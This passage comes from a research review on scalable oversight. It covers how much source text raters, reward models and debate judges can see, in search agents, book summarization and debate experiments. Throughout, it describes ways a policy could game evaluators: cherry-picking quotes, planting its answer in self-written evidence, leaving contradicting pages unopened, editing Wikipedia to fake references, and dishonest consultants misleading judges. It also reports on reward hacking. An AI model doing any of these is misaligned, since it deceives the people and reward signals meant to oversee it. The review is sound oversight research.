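Both arguments are plausible, but the researchers did not test them by having other raters judge the same answers without references. Agreement was 73% between pairs of contractors and 74% between contractors and researchers, counting half an agreement when one person called two answers equal and the other chose a winner. Everyone who was compared could see the references, so these figures don't show how much the references helped.

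The researchers also warn that their procedure encourages cherry-picking. Raters see the quotes the policy selected but not what it passed over, so the policy gains by quoting whatever they are likely to believe, whether or not it represents the evidence fairly. The researchers expected the problem to grow with more capable models and more subjective questions. Both the WebGPT and GopherCite papers suggest debate as a possible remedy, with a model looking for evidence against the answer.

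As an early sign of the problem, Nakano and colleagues mention that WebGPT usually accepted the assumptions built into a question. They tested the effect of such assumptions by asking a skeptical, a neutral and an affirming question about each of 10 conspiracy theories and 10 common misconceptions. The affirming question about the moon landing was "Why did the government fake the moon landing?"

The affirming questions tended to produce inaccurate answers more often, though the researchers considered the sample too small for firm conclusions. They found no clear evidence that the wording changed how often WebGPT affirmed or refuted the false belief. All the models refuted these beliefs more often than they affirmed them, and this tendency was stronger in the larger models.

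This is only indirect evidence of cherry-picking, because the test covered answers, not the selection of quotes. In a direct test, people would read the pages the policy visited and judge whether its quotes represent them fairly. Without such a test, cherry-picking by WebGPT remained a well-founded prediction, but its rate had not been measured.

### R-Search and evidence written by the agent

WebGPT and GopherCite belong to an earlier generation of systems. Many search agents now train on questions with known answers, and the basic reward depends on whether the final answer matches the reference. This reward gives full credit to a lucky guess and none to a useful search that ends in a wrong answer, so developers often add a separate reward for evidence.

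The earlier argument for matching the reward model's view to the rater's doesn't apply here, because no rater's view is involved. Developers instead have to work out which text an agent could use to raise its score without finding anything useful.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *R-Search*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. After its searches, the agent writes a section of evidence and then an answer. A separate frozen model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, receives only the question and the evidence and writes its own answer. The evidence reward is the F1 score between Llama's answer and the reference:

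F1 = 2 × (words in common) / (words in Llama's answer + words in the reference)

If the reference is "central Atlantic Ocean" and Llama answers "Atlantic Ocean", the reward is 2 × 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.8. The agent receives another F1 score for its own answer and a small reward for correct formatting. The researchers chose a scorer from a different model family so that the reward would depend less on the agent's preferences and more on the facts in the evidence.

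The agent writes the evidence itself, which creates a possible loophole. Its instructions are to preserve the original wording, but the published reward checks only that the evidence is in the right place. An agent could write its answer there instead, and Llama would probably repeat it. GopherCite's restriction on quotes prevented this.

*SIGHT* (2026) has a weaker safeguard. It gives a bonus of 0.2 if the reference answer appears anywhere in the evidence that the agent wrote. In principle, an agent could earn this bonus by listing several guesses. R-Search makes that harder because Llama has to produce an answer from the evidence, and extra words lower the answer's F1 score.

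R-Search also reports results for agents trained without the evidence section and its rewards. Averaged over seven datasets, including them raised the F1 score of the agents' answers from 49.2 to 52.4 for the smaller model and from 57.2 to 58.6 for the larger one. On a dataset of questions that require several steps, the smaller model improved from 66.6 to 72.6, while the larger one improved only from 77.5 to 77.7.

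This experiment removes evidence collection along with the reward, so it doesn't isolate the effect of restricting the scorer's view. Writing out the relevant facts may help a model answer even if nobody scores them. A test of the restriction alone would keep the evidence section and compare a Llama scorer that reads only that section with one that also reads the agent's reasoning.

### Leaving out the agent's own words

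Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models*, go further and score none of the agent's text. Their method, ECA, measures how much the retrieved documents raise the probability of the reference answer. The scorer, a frozen copy of the current policy, receives the question and the documents found so far, with duplicates removed, but none of the agent's reasoning or search queries.

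Let D be the set of documents, and let the reference answer consist of L tokens y₁, …, y_L. The score of the documents is

Φ(D) = (1/L) Σ_ℓ log p( y_ℓ | question, D, y₁, …, y_(ℓ−1) )

This is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, so a value closer to zero is better. If a search raises it from −8 to −4, the typical token probability increases by a factor of e⁴, or about 55.

The agent can search up to three times. In the better of the paper's two versions, the credit for search k depends on all the progress from that search to the end:

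U_k = ( Φ(D₃) − Φ(D_(k−1)) ) / 6

In an example from the paper, the score starts at −8, rises to −4 after the first search, falls to −7 after the second, and stays there after the third. The first search gets a credit of 1/6, the second gets −1/2, and the third gets 0. ECA then compares these credits with those from other attempts at the same question and adds a small adjustment to the usual training signal. A search that finds no new documents can't receive a positive adjustment.

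Counting later progress helps with questions that take several steps. One test question was where the country with the code ISO 3166-2:CV is located. An agent trained only on final answers found the name Cabo Verde, repeated its search and gave the country's name as the answer. The ECA agent searched for Cabo Verde's location and correctly answered "central Atlantic Ocean". Finding the name may do little by itself to raise the probability of that answer, but the formula gives the first search part of the credit for later progress.

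The scorer isn't shown the agent's wording because it could contain hints. Suppose a search finds nothing and the agent writes that the answer is probably Barcelona or Real Madrid. A scorer that reads this will rate either answer as more likely, although the evidence hasn't changed. Under ECA, the score can change only if the set of documents changes.

This protection covers the agent's own text, but an agent with enough access might influence the documents. Nakano and colleagues noted that a model able to fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reference that looks reliable. WebGPT could only search and follow existing links, and ECA's agents searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia.

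ECA raised the average share of exactly correct answers on seven datasets from 37.19% to 38.22% for a model with 3 billion parameters and from 37.82% to 42.62% for one with 7 billion. The baseline was GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at each question, with a reward only for the final answer.

Part of the benefit probably comes from questions on which all eight attempts fail. The baseline learns nothing from these because every attempt gets the same reward. With the smaller model, ECA provided a training signal in 97.8% of such cases. It also reduced the share of test questions on which that model repeated a search query from 42.4% to 24.8%.

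The reported ablations test where to apply the credit and how to scale it, but none puts the agent's wording back into the scorer's input. The nearest comparison is with TIPS, an earlier method that also measures the probability of the reference answer but gives the scorer the whole dialogue. ECA scored 4.62 points higher than TIPS with the smaller model and 0.91 points higher with the larger one. However, the TIPS figures come from a separate paper with a different training setup. ECA's baseline, which has no evidence reward, already beat TIPS by 3.59 points with the smaller model, so most of the 4.62-point gap is probably not due to the scorer's restricted input.

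Hiding the agent's words removes one way of gaming the score, but the score is still an imperfect measure of evidence. Wang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a useful document may not immediately make the answer more likely, and that their check for duplicates misses different articles with nearly the same text.

### Other ways to define the evidence

Several other methods from 2026 differ slightly in what they let the reward model see. In *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), the agent adds, removes and links items in an evidence memory. The method then measures how much this memory reduces a frozen model's loss on the reference answer. If the loss falls from 4 without evidence to 1 with it, the memory's value is about (4 − 1) / 4 = 0.75.

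*Clearing the FoG* (2026) trains agents to search a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as linked triples such as (Paris, capital of, France). The evidence reward counts the facts the agent retrieved that are needed for the answer. Correct facts that the agent recalls from memory don't count.

*EG-GRPO* (2026) gives a language model judge a list of claims needed to answer the question and a compressed version of the tool results. The judge finds the first result that explicitly supports each claim. The agent gets credit only for that first result, so retrieving the same evidence again earns no extra credit.

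*EviBack* (2026) also withholds information from the scorer, in this case the reference answer. When all eight attempts at a question fail, a teacher model first assesses the evidence without the reference, then uses the reference to refine its assessment of the answer. This order makes sense because weak evidence can look stronger to someone who already knows the correct answer.

### One source counted several times

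An agent's answer can match the reference answer even when its sources don't justify it. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant that had all passed a correctness check. Of these, 33.2% cited several web addresses whose support for the main claim came from a single origin, such as one news report repeated on several websites. Counting different websites would rarely catch this, because almost every answer passes that test.

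The CSEG framework gives the judge the question, the answer with its citations, and all the retrieved documents, along with details such as each document's website, publication date and level of authority. The judge does not receive the agent's reasoning or a reference answer. Unlike GopherCite's raters, it sees retrieved documents that the agent did not cite, so it can detect some cherry-picking that quotes alone would hide.

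The judge applies a series of checks and stops at the first failure:

| Label | Check that the answer failed |
|---|---|
| 1 | The main claim cites a document that exists and is on the right topic |
| 2 | At least two cited sources support the claim |
| 3 | The support comes from at least two independent origins |
| 4 | The answer does not overlook a conflict between sources |
| 5 | It describes agreement without overstating it, or attributes a disagreement to the right sources |
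| 6 | If sources conflict, it properly weighs their authority, date and consistency |
| 7 | None |

Natural answers rarely reached the later checks, so the researchers created examples by rewriting answers and sometimes adding documents. In early versions, a simple rule based on date format, length and missing web clutter found 90.5% of the added documents with no false alarms, so a reward model could have learned to recognize these documents instead of judging the evidence. After the researchers matched the formatting to that of the surrounding documents, the rule no longer found any.

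The final benchmark has 1,160 examples. Language models checked the labels, and human experts decided which examples to keep. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters gave the correct label 38.3% of the time before training on separate examples and 83.9% afterwards.

Zhao, Hao and colleagues then used this reward model to train another model to write better-supported answers. They kept the retrieved documents fixed, so the model being trained could change only its answer. A different language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the answers to 512 questions. The average label rose from 2.83 to 4.19, and the share of answers with labels from 5 to 7 rose from 19.1% to 40.2%.

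A large part of this improvement came from basic citation, with the number of answers with label 1 falling from 186 to 20. The policy also improved on the independence check. Before training, 123 of the 284 answers that reached this check failed it (43%). After training, 172 of 488 failed (35%). Some of these failures were unavoidable, because an answer can't honestly cite independent sources if all the retrieved documents repeat the same source.

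The experiment does not include a judge with a narrower or wider view, so it can't show how much the chosen view contributed. It also measures how well answers use their sources, not whether the answers are true. Gemini applied the same series of checks as the reward model, so any flaw in those checks would affect both training and evaluation.

Fixing the documents also removed a real search agent's opportunity to influence what the judge sees. Such an agent chooses its own queries and sometimes which results to open. In *SEEDS* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), for example, the agent sees short previews of ten search results and then decides which ones to read in full. If a preview suggests that a page contradicts the answer, the agent can leave that page unopened. A judge that sees only the opened pages would find no conflict, so it should see the previews too.

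## Summarizing texts too long for the evaluator to read

A summarizer works from a fixed source, so unlike a search agent, it can't choose evidence that favors its answer. Anyone could check its summary against the source, but for a novel that would take a day or two of reading. The usual workaround is to summarize in stages, which means the policy writes much of the text that evaluators use to judge its later summaries.

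### Posts short enough for everyone

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI models to summarize Reddit posts of up to 512 tokens in fewer than 48 tokens. The policy received the forum's name, the title, the post and the cue "TL;DR:", internet shorthand for a summary. Raters could see the post when they compared summaries, and the reward model received it too.

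Raters first saw only the summaries and wrote down what they took each one to mean before reading the post. This exposed ambiguities that are hard to notice once you know what the post says.

On one set of comparisons, raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so the raters agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. People disagreed on roughly a quarter of the pairs, even though they had all read the whole source.

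When the researchers swapped the people's roles in a summary, the larger reward model, with 6.7 billion parameters, preferred the original 97.2% of the time. It was less reliable when raters had improved a summary by shortening it, preferring the improved version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

The researchers also trained several policies against an earlier reward model, each with a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting policy. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, people liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. The reward model was given the same posts as the raters, but this did not prevent reward hacking.

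### Summarizing a book in stages

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, moved on to books, mostly fiction, that averaged over 100,000 words. Their models could read only 2,048 tokens at once. People could read the books, but it took them over 12 hours each, plus an hour to write a summary. The procedure therefore splits the job into small tasks:

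1. Software cuts the book into chunks of about 600 tokens, which gives around 200 chunks.
2. The policy summarizes each chunk in at most 128 tokens. It also receives summaries of earlier chunks, so that it knows the story so far.
3. Software joins 10 to 13 chunk summaries in order, and the policy summarizes the result.
4. The process repeats, with up to eight summaries at a time, until one summary covers the whole book. This usually takes four rounds in total.

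The same policy writes the summaries at every level, and it learns from raters' comparisons through the usual training loop. Each summary gets its own reward, so a chunk summary's reward does not fall when it causes problems in higher-level summaries.

Wu and colleagues told raters to judge a summary only against its direct input, which above the first level consists of other summaries. But in practice, raters often worked through the opening chunks in one sitting, so they remembered more of the book than the model received. The researchers later listed this among their mistakes because it complicated the system and gave people and the model different tasks.

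The researchers would have preferred to let raters consult the book when the lower-level summaries were contradictory or confusing. They decided against it because the models had a short context, and because it would have required more engineering and made the raters' task harder.

### One mistake on its way to the top

In an invented novel, Marta hides a ledger so the police won't arrest her brother Paul. The policy mixes up the siblings when it summarizes that chunk.

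| Level | Source the evaluator reads | New summary | Faithful to that source? | Faithful to the book? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The chunk, in which Marta hides the ledger | "Paul hides the ledger from the police." | no | no |
| 2 | Chunk summaries, including the one above | "Paul obstructs the investigation by hiding evidence." | yes | no |
| 3 | Level 2 summaries | "Paul's obstruction divides the family." | yes | no |
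| 4 | Level 3 summaries | "Paul breaks the law and loses his family." | yes | no |

An evaluator at the first level can catch the mistake by reading the chunk, but evaluators at higher levels can't, because a novel in which Paul did hide the ledger could produce the same chunk summaries. As with GopherCite's quotes, a reward model can't tell the two cases apart, and neither can the most careful rater, unless they know the novel.

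Correcting the mistake would even lower the score. If the policy remembered the novel from pretraining and wrote at level 2 that Marta hid the ledger, a conscientious rater would mark this as an error, because the source on the screen names Paul.

Other chunks sometimes help. If Marta confesses later in the book, the evaluator may see two summaries that conflict, but can't tell which one is right.

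The first level can be too narrow as well. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance. Wu and colleagues' policy was given only that passage and summarized it as a request for "her hand in marriage". A rater with the same passage could easily have approved the summary.

Small error rates compound over four rounds. If each round kept 95% of statements accurate and never repaired an earlier mistake, about 81% (0.95⁴) of the statements in the final summary would be accurate.

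### What readers of the whole book found

Wu and colleagues tested the finished summaries on the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, a book review site. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the models' summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15% scored 5. On average, that model's summaries were still far worse than the ones people wrote.

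Ratings for the full-book summaries were also significantly lower than those for the individual tasks at any level. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors accumulating from one level to the next. Raters of an individual task could detect only the errors introduced in that task, but people who had read the book could detect every error left in the final summary.

Errors in lower-level summaries also made the labels for higher-level summaries less reliable, as raters agreed with each other less when the input summaries were less coherent. This may be one reason why training on every level worked no better than training on the first group of chunks and their combined summary. The researchers also mention limited tuning as a possible reason and can't rule out a bug.

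The most common complaint was that the policy confused characters. In the novel *In an Instant*, a girl called Finn dies in a crash and watches over her family as a ghost, while her friend Mo survives. In one summary, Mo dies in the crash but is later at a wedding, where she notices her mother standing alone. Someone who hasn't read the book can tell that something is wrong, but not that the summary has left out Finn, the narrator.

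Newer systems can reintroduce the original text at the higher levels. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025) tested this with Llama 3.1 models on US court cases and recent books, which averaged 156,000 and 133,000 tokens. The method that most often performed best selects important sentences from each chunk and passes them up with the summaries.

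A more radical version discards the intermediate summaries and keeps only source passages. When summarizing the books, two variants raised the smaller model's score on AlignScore, an automatic check against the source, by about 10 points. That probably overstates the benefit, because text built from source passages naturally does well on such a check. Ou and Lapata also found that the intermediate summaries help cover the whole story.

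In these experiments, the policy received the passages. An evaluator could receive them too, and might then catch the ledger mistake if they included the sentence about Marta.

### Grading with the whole book, with extracts and with nothing

The most direct comparison of views is in *FABLES*, by Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024). They avoided paying for reading time by hiring 14 people who had already read recently published novels for pleasure. These readers checked 3,158 claims from summaries of 26 books and quoted evidence where they could. The checking still cost about $40 per summary.

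The researchers then asked language models to judge 723 of the claims, of which the readers had marked 69 as unfaithful. Each grader received a claim with one of four kinds of evidence:

- nothing from the book
- the quotes that the human readers had picked
- five passages of up to 256 tokens, found by keyword search
- the entire book

Graders without evidence did extremely poorly. Quotes picked by humans worked less well than the search results or the whole book. This is a concern for designs like GopherCite's, where the policy picks the quotes, because these quotes came from honest readers who knew the story, and a policy rewarded for looking good is unlikely to choose better ones. The quotes were often short and hard to understand out of context. The search results added up to only about 1% of a typical book, so a little more surrounding text seems to have made a real difference.

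The best grader, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus given the entire book, scored 58.2 out of 100 on F1 for unfaithful claims, a measure that counts both missed errors and false alarms. For example, a grader would score about 58 if it caught 40 of the 69 unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged 29 faithful ones. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because a grader that called every claim faithful would be right 90% of the time without catching any errors. GPT-4 Turbo, also given the entire book, did clearly worse than Claude.

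Those models date from early 2024, and current ones handle long texts much better, so the 58.2 figure is mainly of historical interest. The reasons the task was hard may still apply. Half of the unfaithful claims could be refuted only by indirect reasoning, and some readers said the right citation for a claim about theme or style would be the whole book.

Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, looked more closely at scoring with extracts. They tested six automatic checkers on science fiction stories, legal judgments and sets of computer science papers. For each summary sentence s, their system finds the K most similar sentences in the source and adds some neighbouring text to each, which gives K passages. A checker M then scores the sentence against every passage, and the system keeps the highest score:

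score(s) = max( M(s, passage₁), …, M(s, passage_K) )

The summary's score is the average over its sentences. Including more neighbouring text made the checkers more stable in some fields, but none was reliable throughout. They did worse on dense claims that resemble many parts of the source. Most also gave different scores when the researchers reworded a summary without changing its meaning, such as by replacing a statement with an equivalent negation.

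The formula itself fails to penalize two kinds of error. If a sentence scores 0.9 against one passage and 0.05 against a later passage that retracts it, its final score is still 0.9. And since the average covers only sentences in the summary, leaving out the story's main event doesn't lower the score.

Newer benchmarks test reward models directly on long material. The one in *LongRM* (2025) supplies a question, a long source text and several answers, and reports accuracy by source length. This can help a developer see how long a text can get before showing the reward model all of it stops being an advantage. Long answers can also be a problem. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) found that reward models with good overall results did significantly worse at judging long pieces of writing.

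### Omissions, contradictions and inventions

Of the views that Kim and colleagues compared, having no source loses the most accuracy, followed by isolated quotes. That ranking covers unfaithful claims in general. Which kinds of error an evaluator can find depends on what each view contains:

| Evaluator's source | Contradiction of the source | Invented detail | Important omission |
|---|---|---|---|
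| None | Only if the summary also contradicts itself or common knowledge | Only if it is implausible | Only if it leaves an obvious gap |
| Quotes chosen for each claim | If a quote contains the conflict | The quote may lack support, but the rest of the book might have it | Rarely |
| Passages found by searching for each claim | If the search finds the conflict | Same problem, with more text to check | Rarely |
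| Summaries from the level below | If this level introduced it | If this level introduced it | If the lower summaries kept the missing fact |
| Full source | Yes, in principle | Yes, in principle | Yes, if the evaluator looks for omissions |

Restricting a grader's view most weakens its ability to catch omissions. Quotes and search results start from something the summary mentions, so they seldom lead to what it left out. Even a grader with the full source will miss omissions if it checks one claim at a time, as Kim and colleagues' graders did. Their human readers also commented on each summary as a whole and often complained about missing events, details and themes. A grader would need a separate instruction to list the important events in the source and look for them in the summary.

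Invented details are difficult to check for a different reason. An evaluator has to consider the whole book to show that something never happens in it, whereas one passage can be enough to establish a contradiction. For example, Wu and colleagues' policy added characters from the *Hunger Games* trilogy to its summary of a prequel in which they don't appear. A fan who hadn't read the prequel might have found this plausible.

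### Critiques that direct raters to flaws

Even raters who can open the full source may not read all of it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tried to help raters with critiques from a language model that had received the whole passage.

Raters had to find flaws in summaries that answered a question about a passage of roughly 2,000 to 3,800 tokens. They could read as much of the passage as they needed. Half the time, they also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could use, edit or ignore. Some summaries came from the model, some from people, and some from people who had deliberately planted a flaw that was hard to detect. One of the planted flaws, for instance, was a claim that soldiers had taken a girl's mother, when in the story they took her father.

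With the model's help, raters found about 50% more flaws. They found the planted flaw in 45% of the misleading summaries, up from 27% without help but still less than half. The people who wrote those summaries also checked whether the raters' criticisms were valid. About the same share passed with help (71%) as without it (73%), so the raters had not simply accepted more bad criticisms.

Most of the additional criticisms were about missing information, and many were minor. The number of inaccuracies found rose only modestly. Critiques therefore complement quotes and search results, which are better suited to checking what a summary says.

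The benefit was less clear for comparisons, which reward models usually learn from. In an earlier experiment, the researchers gave raters critiques to help them choose between two summaries, and used the combined judgment of five unassisted people as the correct answer. Critiques written by people improved accuracy, but the gains from model-written critiques were small and within the margin of error. The test may have been too strict, since a rater who noticed a flaw that the five others had missed would have been marked wrong.

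Critiques are also limited to flaws that the model can put into words. Saunders and colleagues compared two ways of using the model to choose the better of two summaries. In one, it predicted directly whether each summary had flaws. In the other, it wrote a critique of each, and people judged how serious the criticism was. The direct predictions led to better choices, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. The model seemed to detect problems that its critiques did not explain, although some of its cues may have been superficial, such as the writing style of a careless author.

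## Debate before a judge who cannot see the source

Critiques like those Saunders and colleagues gave their raters can point to something a summary omitted. Debate makes this criticism competitive, with two models arguing about an answer and each trying to persuade a judge who knows less than they do. If one model ignores a passage that weakens its case, the other has a reason to quote it.

Many debate experiments hide the source from the judge. The long-term aim is to help people supervise AI systems that know more or reason better than they do. When this research began, models were weaker than people at most tasks, so researchers created a gap in knowledge by giving the debaters a text or image and withholding it from the judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* and described this substitution as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more".

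A restricted reward model really does have this gap in information. The experiments help show how far an opposing debater can make up for the missing text.

### How a judge can settle a question by checking very little

In the basic game, both debaters state an answer and then take turns making short statements until the judge picks a winner. The method assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

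Irving and colleagues use prime numbers to explain why a short debate might be enough. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are among the first 2²⁰ numbers, roughly a million. The judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime. Alice gives the total and the count for each half. If the total is wrong, at least one of the half counts must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, picks out a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 20 splits, they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests it.

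The judge has tested only one number in a million. This is still good evidence for Alice's total, because Bob would have led the judge to a mistake if there had been one.

Irving and colleagues showed that with perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick checks can decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. With a single debater, the same judge can decide only questions in NP, where a correct answer comes with a proof that is quick to check. Real debaters are not perfect, so the result does not show how well debate works in practice.

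### A judge who sees six pixels

The first experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Irving and colleagues trained a neural network to recognize a digit from a few randomly chosen non-black pixels. They then froze this network and used it as the judge.

The two debaters saw the whole digit. One had to argue for the correct label and the other for a false one. They named their digits and took turns revealing one pixel at a time, for a total of four or six. They could choose misleading pixels but couldn't lie about what a pixel showed. The judge gave each possible digit a score, and the debater whose digit scored higher won. A search program, not a trained model, chose each move by trying out 10,000 continuations.

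| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no debate | Debate in which the liar can change its story | Debate in which the liar names a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column contains the main results, but they are not fully comparable with the random-pixel results, because the judge chose between two digits in the last column and among ten when it saw random pixels. The researchers partly offset this advantage by playing a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counting the image as a loss if any lie worked. In the middle column, the judge chose among all ten digits, and the liar won if the judge chose any wrong digit. Accuracy still rose by about 12 and 15 percentage points, even though the liar picked half of the pixels.

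The most successful lies were claims that a 5 was an 8 or a 4 was a 9. Debaters could reveal only non-black pixels, so the honest debater couldn't point to the empty space where an 8 would have had a stroke. The single quotations that GopherCite gave as evidence were similarly poor at proving a negative.

Irving and colleagues warn that debate works only if the revealed evidence can't be false. Debaters can't usefully argue about a coin toss if nobody reveals the coin. But debaters don't have to reveal everything. In an informal version with people, the debaters discussed a photo of a cat or a dog, and each could reveal just one pixel. If Alice falsely said that a pixel was green, Bob could reveal it and win. If Bob chose not to reveal a pixel she had described, the judge had a reason to believe her.

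### Questions about a story the judge has not read

Later experiments replaced pixels with text from QuALITY, a reading comprehension dataset. The debaters read a science fiction story of roughly 6,000 to 7,000 tokens, while the judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted. Each question had a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. Because the stories were fictional and little known, judges could seldom rely on prior knowledge.

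Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one expert argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. The experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this setup as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which raters can't tell true answers from false ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

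Michael and colleagues had people play every role. Twelve of their 19 participants were undergraduates on New York University's debate team. In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotes. The software highlighted the quotes so that the judge knew they were genuine. Consultants could write twice as much, which kept the total per round the same as in a debate.

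The judge decided when to stop and received a score of

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who reached 90% after two extra rounds would score about −0.25, while one who stopped immediately at 50% would score −1. The small penalty mattered because debaters could eventually have revealed the whole story.

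Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the human debaters with language models. In the main experiment, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a preference model chose the most persuasive. Each debate or consultancy lasted three rounds and was limited to 900 words in total. A program labelled each quote as verified if it exactly matched text in the story, apart from punctuation and capitalization, and as unverified otherwise. Judges were told to trust only verified quotes.

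| Experiment | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges and human debaters (Michael and colleagues) | not tested | 74% | 84% | about 92.5% (estimate) |
| Human judges and AI debaters (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% (estimate) |
| AI judge and AI debaters (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

The first row covers 154 debates and 96 consultancies. Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but developed the consultancy procedure only in June, so participants and conditions did not match perfectly across the two. Khan and colleagues' main human test collected 953 judgments from 21 judges, but on only 47 questions. Judges who could ask the debaters questions did no better than those who read a finished transcript.

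The two projects got different results with AI debaters. When Michael and colleagues used an earlier version of GPT-4, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, with no detectable difference between the two. The model quoted less than half as much of the story per round as people did. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer as a consultant and 74% of the time when it argued for the correct one. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

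More persuasive models therefore make consultancy riskier. When Khan and colleagues selected more strongly for persuasive arguments, an AI judge became less accurate in consultancies and more accurate in debates. They selected among finished arguments rather than training the models, but the result is encouraging for using debate to supply rewards.

The judges' mistakes help explain the difference. In 74% of the wrong verdicts in Khan and colleagues' consultancies, the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. If the consultant offered no contrary quote, the judge couldn't tell whether none existed or the consultant was hiding one. In debates, the most common problem was the honest side's poor choice of quotes, which contributed to 67% of wrong verdicts. Michael and colleagues found the same pattern in their smaller set of errors, at 52% for consultancies and 46%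 for debates.

### Better judgement or missing text?

Researchers disagree about why debate worked in these experiments. The exchange of arguments may have helped judges reason about the question, or the debaters may simply have supplied text that the judges lacked.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three of the tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the others, which covered areas such as mathematics, logic and general knowledge, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models of varying strength each served as judge.

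When the article was hidden from them, every judge except the weakest did better with debate than with consultancy or no help. But all the judges did best when they could read the article. When nothing was hidden, debate still beat consultancy but had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. With debate, GPT-3.5 did better than when answering alone, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant change, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself.

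Khan and colleagues had a similar result when they tried debate on ten benchmarks with nothing hidden. It beat the model's best unaided method only on TruthfulQA. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had found that short debates on QuALITY did not significantly help human judges. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) lists several possible reasons why later researchers succeeded: their debates were longer, their judges could ask questions, and the judges couldn't read any of the story.

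Khan and colleagues removed parts of the debaters' turns and found that an AI judge was most accurate when it saw only the quotes, less accurate when it saw quotes and arguments together, and least accurate with arguments alone. This is the most direct evidence that debate mainly supplies missing text. The arguments seem to have helped the dishonest side more than the honest one.

However, the amount of text can't be the whole explanation. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average and debaters only 3.5%, yet judges were ten points more accurate in debates. The researchers suggest that a claim needs less evidence when a well-informed opponent doesn't dispute it, much like the unrevealed pixel in the photo game. Debaters may also have chosen better passages to reveal. A dishonest consultant can quote at length and still avoid the decisive passage,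 but in a debate the opponent will quote it.

In the hidden-story experiments with AI judges, most of the benefit of debate seems to come from supplying the judge with the right text. The experiments are therefore weaker evidence that debate can help with problems that are too hard for the judge, but a rater with a restricted view needs this kind of help. If the source is short enough to read, developers should probably just show it to the rater. An opposing debater is more useful when reading the whole source is impractical.

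Consultancy may look worse than it should because the experimenters force the consultant to defend wrong answers half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore also looked at cases where the model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. On the hidden-article tasks, the model chose correctly for 88% of the questions, so judges could do well simply by believing the consultant. They were more accurate overall with a consultant than with a debate.

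Judges found the consultant about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right, so training on their verdicts would have reinforced its mistakes. Debate exposed far more of the wrong choices, but it also led judges to reject some right ones.

### Critiques when nothing is hidden

More recent experiments with stronger models show that debate can help even when the judge sees the whole problem. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), one model proposes a solution and argues for it, and a critic then says whether it agrees and why. Neither has to defend a position it believes is false. A weaker model judges whether the solution is correct.

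The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids. The baseline was the same procedure without the critic. Elasky and colleagues measured macro-F1, which averages the judge's F1 scores for recognizing correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. They also read some transcripts to see how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves.

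| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Correct verdicts the judge had checked, without → with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
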